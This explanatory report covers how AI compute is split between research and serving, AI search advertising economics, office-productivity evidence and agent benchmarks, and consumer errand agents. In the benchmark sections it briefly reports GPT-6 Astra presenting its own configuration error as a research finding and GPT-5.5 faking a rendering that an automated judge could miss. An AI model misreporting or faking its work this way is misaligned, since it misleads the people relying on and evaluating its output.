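Amazon's Andy Jassy has estimated that 80 to 90% of AI infrastructure will serve customers. But Anthropic, one of Amazon's main cloud customers, puts about 60% of its compute spending into research, which seems hard to reconcile with his estimate.

The two figures describe different sets of machines. For example, a cloud company might have 100 chips. A lab rents 25 of them and uses 15 for research and ten for its own customers. Other businesses rent the remaining 75 and only run finished models on them. The lab's research share is 60%, but 85% of the cloud company's chips are serving customers. The research share of the whole cloud falls as more businesses use AI without developing it.

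Jassy's estimate is also a forecast, and it probably did not hold for all of Amazon's machines in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used around 58% of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of that year. If 60% of that was for research, Anthropic's research alone took about 35% of the capacity, leaving at most 65% for serving. Anthropic might have done more of its research on other chips, so this is only a rough check. Jassy also has a commercial reason to expect steady demand from paying customers, because Amazon makes money from most of its AI chips only when somebody rents them.

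The word "customer" is also ambiguous, because a lab is itself a customer of a cloud company. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. From SpaceX's point of view, the whole site now serves a customer, even if Anthropic uses every chip to train models.

At Google, the categories overlap. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes businesses using Gemini, a DeepMind model, as well as outside firms renting chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. The cloud share and the DeepMind share therefore include some of the same chips.

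A similar calculation for the whole world brings Jassy's estimate and the labs' figures close together. If the five labs used 38% of the world's AI compute and put a little over half of that into research, frontier research took about a fifth of the total. This assumes the other labs divide their compute roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do, for which there is only weak evidence. Alphabet's accounts suggest that DeepMind used around a million H100 equivalents for research, which would be over 60% of its compute. The remaining four-fifths is near the bottom of Jassy's range, but it includes smaller companies' research and the training of recommender systems, so less than four-fifths was serving customers.

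### How much should a lab spend on training?

There is a theoretical reason to expect training and inference to use similar amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with the apparent coincidence that training one model took about as much computing power as a year of answering questions with it. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much computing power to process in training as in inference.

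Epoch AI's explanation is that a developer can partly substitute compute for training a model for compute for running it, and vice versa. A small model trained for longer than usual can match a bigger one and takes less compute to run. A weaker model can often do as well as a stronger one if it works through a problem in steps, or tries many times and keeps the best answer. A 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson found that each such technique could cut one kind of compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for increasing the other by slightly more than that.

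Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times as much training would let it give users answers of the same quality with a tenth of the inference. Making that change would cut its total compute from 101 units to 20.

The general rule covers trades that aren't one-for-one. Suppose β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, and a lab uses T compute for training and I for inference. A small increase in training adds compute proportional to βT and saves compute proportional to αI. The lab should train more if the saving is larger than the addition and less if it is smaller, so total compute is lowest when βT = αI. Training's best share of the total, T/(T + I), is therefore α/(α + β).

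If α = 2 and β = 1, ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of 100, and the formula assigns two-thirds of total compute to training. A lab that splits 300 units evenly between the two therefore uses more compute than it needs. It can raise training from 150 units to about 189 (a tenth of an order of magnitude) and cut inference from 150 to about 95 (two-tenths). Performance stays the same and the total falls to about 283, divided almost exactly two to one. A lab that starts with 200 units for training and 100 for inference gains nothing from the same step, because its total would rise to about 315.

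The result doesn't depend much on the exact exchange rate. One side would cost more than ten times as much as the other only if α were more than ten times β or less than a tenth of it, and the 2023 survey found no ratio that extreme.

The argument also depends on other assumptions. The lab must know how much people will use the model before training it, and must be able to move compute freely between training and inference. A unit of compute must cost the same for both, although chips get cheaper over time and most inference happens after training. The lab must also still have ways to reduce inference spending by spending more on training. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible point of failure. A lab that had already used every known way to make its model cheaper to run could still spend far more on inference than on training, and more training spending would not reduce the inference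 bill.

The formula also leaves out experiments, which limits what it can explain about the labs' budgets. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs and about $2 billion on inference, so training was 20% of the two combined. If all research counts as training, the share is 71%. Neither share is a proper test of the formula, which compares one model's training with all the later use of that model. A year's accounts compare the development of future models with the use of existing ones. OpenAI's even split in 2025 matches what the formula gives when α equals β, but this may be a coincidence.

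### Nobody publishes what inference is for

The most useful figure for the six purposes would be each one's share of inference, but no public data show it. The same model can answer a search question, draft a contract and provide companionship, often for one subscription fee, so a lab's accounts would not separate the purposes even if it published them in full.

Usage studies can fill only part of the gap because they usually count conversations or messages, which is a poor measure of compute. Suppose a simple question takes 1,000 tokens and an agent working on software takes a million. If only one request in a hundred came from an agent, agents would still use about 91% of the tokens. A count of messages would therefore show mostly simple questions, even though most of the chips were used to write software. Message counts might also overstate companionship's share of chip use, because a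 friendly exchange of short messages needs few tokens.

Other evidence suggests that agents, and therefore office work, take a large and growing part of inference, especially at Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth in demand in early 2026 mainly to coding and agent tasks, and links it to a roughly 30% rise in AI processor rental prices. Parekh credits Anthropic's revenue growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and other office tasks. Revenue is an imperfect guide to compute, though, since a lab may earn far more per token from one product than from another. OpenAI serves around a billion people, so its mix of uses could be quite different.

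Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure measures what the installed chips could do if they ran agents, not how many were running them.

Some inference is for a lab's own research. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents in their work, and the value of that use at list prices was recently doubling about every month. The computation is the same as when a customer runs the agent, but its purpose is to develop the next model. As labs hand more of their research to agents, counting only training as research will understate how much compute goes to research.

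## Can AI search earn enough to pay for itself?

Search is the most profitable business among the six purposes, but so far AI has made each search more expensive to answer and less valuable to advertisers. Google can afford this because its search business brings in about $250 billion a year. OpenAI began showing ads only in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning about a dollar a year for each weekly user of ChatGPT.

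### How a page of links makes money

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers copy web pages, and the engine builds an index of what each page contains. When somebody types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index, ranks them and returns a list of links. It also runs an auction among advertisers who want to reach people making that query. The engine ranks the ads by their bids and by how likely people are to click them, and the winning ads appear above or below the ordinary results. An advertiser normally pays only when someone clicks.

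Search revenue is roughly the number of queries times paid clicks per query times the average price of a click. Many queries, such as one asking for the capital of Peru, earn nothing because no advertiser wants to reach the people making them. Queries about things people buy, such as insurance or running shoes, pay for the rest. A results page suits advertising because people use it to decide which site to visit next, and an advertisement gives them another option.

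### What a chatbot does with the same question

A chatbot that uses the web first turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns pages, and the system copies relevant passages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer one token at a time, with links to the pages it drew on. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, work in much the same way, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). The paper contrasts them with chatbot answers that rely only on what a model learned in training.

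The chatbot's answer costs more than a search because the chatbot runs a search, then also reads the results and writes a reply. Companies rarely disclose the cost of an answer, so this is a rough estimate. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers, to process each token, with two operations per parameter. Reading 5,000 tokens of web pages and writing 500 tokens then takes about 1,100 trillion operations. A chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second, running at 30% of that speed, needs 3.7 seconds. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the answer costs about 0.2 cents. A model that runs many searches and reasons at length might use ten times as many tokens and cost two cents.

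The answer also leaves less room for advertisements. OpenAI puts them below the response and, according to TechInformed, doesn't show them in some situations, including temporary chats, logged-out use and the moments after ChatGPT generates an image. Someone who already has an answer also has less reason to click on anything. But a person who spends ten minutes describing a kitchen renovation reveals far more than one who types a three-word query, which could make each click more valuable.

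### OpenAI turns to advertising

ChatGPT first earned consumer revenue from subscriptions. When OpenAI turned to advertising, Search Engine Land noted that Altman had earlier warned ads could erode trust. OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, according to the dated updates in its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, wrote on January 16 that OpenAI was starting a test, but OpenAI had only announced it that day. OpenAI's updates give no single date for a wider launch because the company expanded country by country.

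| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 16 | OpenAI announces a US test |
| February 9 | The US test begins |
| March 26 | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| May | OpenAI opens Ads Manager, a self-service tool for advertisers |
| May 7 | OpenAI announces pilots in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| By August 11 | Advertising is running in those five countries |
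| August 31 | OpenAI announces a $1 billion run rate and availability in over 40 countries |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which says the business reached $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. That fits a February 9 launch if the business reached $1 billion a few days before the announcement.

OpenAI shows the advertisements to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month, according to Marketing Dive. It matches them to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. It excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and says advertising does not influence answers. Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day, so OpenAI is in effect giving those who keep them on more computing power in return for their attention.

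Self-service let small businesses buy advertisements without going through a sales team. OpenAI's advertising run rate was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. It was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure may be a seasonal peak.

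A fast-growing business's run rate overstates its sales for the year. Eastmoney's *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI aimed for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026. Even if the run rate stood at $1 billion from February 9 to the end of August, $2 billion through the autumn and $3 billion in December, revenue for the year would be only about $1.3 billion.

It is also unclear whether the advertisements work well. OpenAI cites one online shop that got back three times what it spent. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results. A single success chosen by the seller is weak evidence, and so are complaints on social media. Whether advertisers renew their budgets after the holidays will be better evidence.

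### What AI answers have done to Google's revenue

Google has two main AI search products. AI Overviews appear on the ordinary results page. AI Mode is a separate, conversational search that Google opened to all US users in May 2025.

For a while, these products coincided with faster growth in Google's search revenue. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that search revenue rose 19% from a year earlier in the first quarter. *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026) reports that growth slowed to 17% in the second quarter, after four quarters of acceleration. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts it at 12% in the third.

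Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, partly blamed AI Mode, which earns less per query than ordinary search. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reports that he also cited exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending, and did not say how much less AI Mode earns. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, but investors were also reacting to disappointing profits and heavy capital spending.

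Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that paid clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in revenue. Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. If they grew by more than 8%, people clicked on fewer ads per search. However, Google gave no figure for query growth, and its click count also includes Gmail, Maps and Google Play.

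Schindler argued that AI Mode will pay off later because most of its queries are ones people would not otherwise have made. But it could still reduce revenue if it earns too little per query. Suppose 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries are additional and the other 40 replace ordinary searches that would have earned one cent each. AI Mode must then earn an average of 0.4 cents per query to replace the lost 40 cents. In general, AI Mode adds revenue only if the ratio of its earnings per query to those of ordinary search exceeds the fraction of its queries that replace ordinary searches. Google also has to pay for the extra computing.

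Some reports make the damage sound worse than it is. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relays a New York Times report that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. It did so because cloud revenue doubled. If cloud revenue had stayed flat, search would have made up about 57% of the total, slightly more than a year earlier. The same article describes a marketer who cut one client's monthly search budget from $2,000 to $500, but across Google as a whole both clicks and prices rose. Google is not retreating either. It extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries in the week its shares fell, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*

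### One dollar against sixty

OpenAI earns far less advertising revenue per user than Google. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so an advertising run rate of $1 billion comes to about $1 per user per year. Google's search revenue was $63.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $253 billion at an annual rate. For illustration, the table assumes that four billion people use Google search each week and 2.5 billion each day.

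| Business | Yearly pace | Users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advertising, August | $1bn | 1bn weekly | $1 |
| ChatGPT advertising, after Cyber Monday | $3bn | 1bn weekly (August count) | $3 |
| Google search | $253bn | 4bn weekly (assumed) | $63 |
| Google search | $253bn | 2.5bn daily (assumed) | $101 |

A service has more weekly users than daily users, so the same revenue is larger per daily user. Someone who searches only on Tuesdays, for example, counts as a weekly user all year but as a daily user only on Tuesdays. Comparing ChatGPT's revenue per weekly user with Google's revenue per daily user would therefore exaggerate the gap. The gap is also wider because Google's figure includes revenue from Maps and other products, and because many ChatGPT users could not yet see advertisements.

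A dollar pays for about 490 answers at 0.2 cents each, or nine a week over a year, but only about one a week at two cents each. Advertising at the August rate could therefore cover a light user's simple questions but not long research tasks. Actual spending suggests a larger shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $8 billion on inference in 2025, or $8 for each of a billion users, though that total includes work for subscribers and businesses, who pay separately.

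OpenAI doesn't need to match Google's revenue per user to cover its costs. One Go subscriber brings in $96 a year. The market for generative AI advertising may also grow quickly. WPP Media, an advertising group, projects that it will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030 (Axios, 2026). Google would take much of that, partly in place of money it already earns from ordinary search.

### Where wrong answers come from

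Mistakes are harder to notice in an AI answer than in a page of links, because the system has already done much of the work of judging the sources. Even when the answer cites its sources, the system may have retrieved a page that is wrong or out of date, or the model may have misreported a good one.

Some questions leave little room for either kind of error. Voting rules differ by place and change between elections, so a page that was right two years ago may be wrong now. A voter who gets the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote, so even one wrong answer in ten would be too many. Even a very capable model can give the wrong date if the only page it receives is an old one.

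### Publishers lose visits

AI search depends on pages written by other people, many of whom earn money from advertisements that visitors see. The best evidence that AI answers reduce visits comes from a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which followed 1,000 users for two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, but users were no more satisfied.

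Links inside the answers do little to make up for this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of users and found that they very rarely clicked on sources cited in AI Overviews. It counted only the first three cited links, and because its data are observational, it cannot show that the overviews caused this behaviour. Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, describes a study of more than 1,000 users that found AI Mode sent fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked it.

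Publishers' own figures show a smaller fall. In a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade group, the median publisher's visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down 10% from a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported losses as gains. The survey covers all searches, including those without an AI answer, and does not separate AI's effect from other changes. Results also vary by site. The study of website traffic found a fall at Wikipedia but cites other research that found more activity on Reddit, a frequent source for AI Overviews.

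### Cheaper answers and better sources

AI search already finds and summarises pages well enough for a billion people to use it. A more capable model would not by itself create more space for advertisements or make anyone click on them. Cheaper inference would help because halving the cost of an answer doubles the number of answers that a dollar of advertising revenue can pay for. For facts such as voting deadlines, a reliable connection to official pages would probably improve answers more than a better model would.

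Research on capability still helps search, because it produces small models that match older large ones at lower cost, and a stronger model may be better at noticing that a page is out of date. But search doesn't need anything close to AGI, and its remaining problems are mostly commercial, including the possible cost of source material. Google already has a data-sharing agreement with Reddit. If other publishers win payment for their material, every answer could cost more to produce, and AI search will have to earn enough to pay publishers as well as buy chips.

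## Do AI tools make office work more productive?

AI tools speed up many office tasks, and businesses pay billions of dollars for them. There is much less evidence that the tools make companies more profitable, and US productivity figures show no clear acceleration. AI agents have quickly become better at doing whole pieces of work. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of a sample of freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept, and by November 2026 the best score was 41.3%.

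### What businesses buy

Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write, test and repair software at a programmer's request. Document assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot work inside email, word processors and spreadsheets, usually for a monthly fee per employee. More general agents operate a computer much as a clerk would. OpenAI, for example, markets its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and drafting summaries.

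Businesses that build their own software around a model pay by the token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2's predecessor cost $10 and $50 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At the new prices, an agent that reads two million tokens of files and writes 100,000 tokens costs $20 to run.

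Anthropic said in late 2025 that businesses provided about 80% of its revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put OpenAI's share at about 40% in January 2026 and expected it to approach half by the end of the year. These shares are only a rough guide to spending on office work, because they include revenue from firms that build AI into products for their own customers and may miss employees who pay for their own subscriptions.

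Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. It also reports that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending in mid-2026 and looking for cheaper models. Uber used up its annual AI budget in one quarter.

Sales of AI tools show that buyers expect a benefit, but "more productive" can mean that a worker finishes a task faster, a firm earns more, or a machine does a whole job. A lawyer may draft contracts in half the time, but the firm earns nothing extra if it keeps the same staff and wins no more clients.

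### Experiments on single tasks

Researchers test whether AI speeds up a task by giving the tool to randomly chosen workers and comparing them with the rest. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) asked professionals such as marketers and consultants to complete short writing assignments, and offered half of them ChatGPT. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, some of whom were given a tool that suggests the next lines of code. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave Copilot to randomly chosen employees for six months.

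In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The programmers had worked on their projects for about five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

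| Experiment | Participants | Work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes | 40% less time; quality up 18% |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers | Their ordinary work | 26% more tasks completed |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers at 66 firms | Email, meetings and documents | Two fewer hours a week on email, among those who used it |
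| METR, 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | 246 tasks in familiar projects | 19% more time |
| METR follow-up, returning participants | Part of a group of 57 | Over 800 tasks across the whole group | 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR follow-up, new recruits | The rest of the 57 | As above | 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) |

The gains were largest on short, self-contained writing tasks. The programmers in METR's trial already knew their code well, so they had less to gain from the AI's suggestions and still had to check them. They mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time. Much of the other evidence on AI at work comes from asking people how much time they save, so it may contain the same error.

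METR began the follow-up in August 2025, with newer tools. It published the results in February 2026 and warned that they probably understated the time AI saved. Between 30% and 50% of participants had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed the largest savings. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

The 2025 slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since it was measured among experts using early-2025 tools. But no trial in the table tested the agents that businesses were buying in late 2026, and such trials will be harder to run as people become less willing to work without AI.

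### Few companies can put a number on it

Ryan Hammond, an economist at Goldman Sachs, examined what companies told investors about AI in the first-quarter earnings season of 2026, according to the Chinese finance site Wallstreetcn (2026). About 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity, but only 11% gave a figure for a productivity gain in a particular use, up from 10% a quarter earlier. Only 2% gave a figure for the effect on earnings, up from 1%.

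Executives would like to show shareholders a return on their AI spending, so the 2% suggests that few had found a large, measurable one. Changes in sales, prices and staffing could easily hide smaller gains. Hammond's note also gives a total self-reported productivity gain of 2.2% across all workers, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Only 12.6% of people used AI every day.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Their pay and hours did not measurably change, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 1%. However, the records end in 2024, before agents were in wide use.

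National figures are no clearer. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, helped by the AI build-out, but building data centres adds to economic output whether or not they improve office work.

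### Can an agent do the whole project?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can replace a freelancer on a complete piece of work. Its 240 projects are mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, and they include architecture, animation, product design, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours.

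Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the work the professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

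In October 2025, most of the failed submissions fell far short. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some submissions had more than one of these problems. One typical fault was a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. The best agent, Manus, completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

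| Date | Best agent so far | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before the July 2026 update | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November result comes from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 41% by about six percentage points in either direction, which is small compared with the rise.

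Some of the improvement came from how the evaluators ran the models. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The 2025 models might have scored higher with the same help. But a business deciding what to buy can treat the model and its surrounding software as one product.

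The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at the excluded work.

### A more flattering test

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave a far better impression of AI than the Remote Labor Index, which appeared in the same month. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation ranked human and AI work without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83%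 for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The kind of work probably explains more of the gap than the length of the tasks. GDPval's tasks are shorter, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their Remote Labor Index contains more design, video and 3D modelling, where agents struggle to see their own mistakes.

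GDPval also starts by giving the model everything it needs to know, while an office worker often has to find out what the boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to how GDPval chose its occupations. They argue that fields should not be chosen by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. They say Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design, law and finance, where a stronger model is worth more. Those fields are sensible for comparing the best models, but they would exaggerate AI's value to an ordinary office.

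Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. They still count this as failure because they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

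In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models did not meet the employee standard either. The sample was small, with eleven tasks at one research group, but the people who set the standard knew exactly what they needed.

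### Are young workers losing out?

If AI were replacing office workers, employment should fall in the occupations where AI is most useful. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a decline in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that were in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help automate.

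Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, compared with 6% overall.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Exposed occupations now employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and there is no similar gap among experienced workers.

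Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and the evidence is mixed. The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to support their own work. High interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

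Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the US and Britain, according to a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

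Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence in November that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general slowdown. But in the American payroll data, young people's employment grew in the less exposed jobs. AI could be affecting entry-level hiring in some countries and not others, or the studies could reflect different local causes. None of these studies supports the claim that AI has already replaced office workers in large numbers.

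### Where the gains go

A large time saving on one task becomes a small saving on the whole job because most jobs contain many tasks. Using a computer is usually only one of them, as Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. A programmer who spends 30% of the week writing code and does it in 40% less time saves 12% of the week. If colleagues then have to review twice as much code, the team saves less.

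Somebody also has to check the AI's work. Suppose a project takes a person H hours, checking the AI's version takes C hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. A worker who tries the AI first, and does the project by hand if it fails, spends C + (1 − p)H hours on average. This saves time only if C is less than p × H. For an 11.5-hour project, checking must take less than about 17 minutes if the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, or about four hours and 45 minutes if it succeeds 41.3% of the time.

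Having another AI check the work does not yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but its estimates of two new models' success rates were more than double what human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It faked a picture with an image generator, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model file.

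Workers who save time with AI do not necessarily produce more. Dillon and colleagues found that people with Copilot spent less time on email and worked less outside normal hours, but detected no change in the amount or mix of their work. The saved time may benefit employees without adding to their employer's earnings. Even when costs fall, competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers, and firms also have to pay for the AI.

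The national effect is smaller still. Suppose office work makes up 40% of all working hours, AI could help with a quarter of that work, people use it for half of those tasks, and it cuts the time those tasks take by 30%. Together, these figures imply a saving of 1.5% of the nation's working hours. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

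AI companies can sell a great deal to businesses even if productivity figures are weak. A $100 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves two hours of an employee's time at $50 an hour, which is little more than 1% of a working month.

The statistics also predate the latest tools. The American payroll data end in June 2026 and Hammond's count covers the first quarter, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. Hong, Burnham and Bye expect much larger economic effects as AI meets the full human standard on more tasks, because people can then hand those tasks over completely. They dropped one task, making basic charts, from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

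## Can AI agents run people's errands?

AI agents can already compare prices, fill in forms, book travel and pay for things. Meta's agent, Muse, had 5.2 million daily users by the end of November 2026, less than three months after its launch. There is much less evidence of how often agents complete real errands correctly. Some obstacles, such as shops that refuse to deal with agents, would remain even if the models improved.

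### What is on offer

Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, wants an agent "capable of helping you across everything in your life", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. In practice, this is what OpenAI means by "personal AGI" and Meta by "personal superintelligence". Unlike a chatbot, a personal agent remembers its user's affairs and can act on them. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves.

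| Company | Agent | Availability | Published users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse | Free, with $20 and $100 monthly plans; US from September, UK from late November | Over 10 million accounts in October; 5.2 million daily users by the end of November |
| OpenAI | Dots | Costliest plans from September 29; Plus subscribers from December 2 | No figure |
| Google | Gemini's task mode | Free in six countries since November | No figure for the agent; 1 billion a month for the whole Gemini app |
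| Amazon | Shopping agent | No details | No figure |

Mark Zuckerberg gave Muse's account figure, which covers the US and Canada, on his October call with analysts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) gives the daily figure, which had been 2.1 million in early October. Muse is growing fast, but 3.64 billion people use Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp each day, about 700 times as many as use Muse.

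Google's agent is harder to measure because it is part of an app that people also use for ordinary questions. Its task mode used to cost $19.99. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the US it can now also telephone businesses in all but five states and pay by card. Amazon's agent is for shopping. The Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) describes agents from Amazon, OpenAI and Google that find products, add an item to the user's basket when its price falls, and can pay and place the order for the user.

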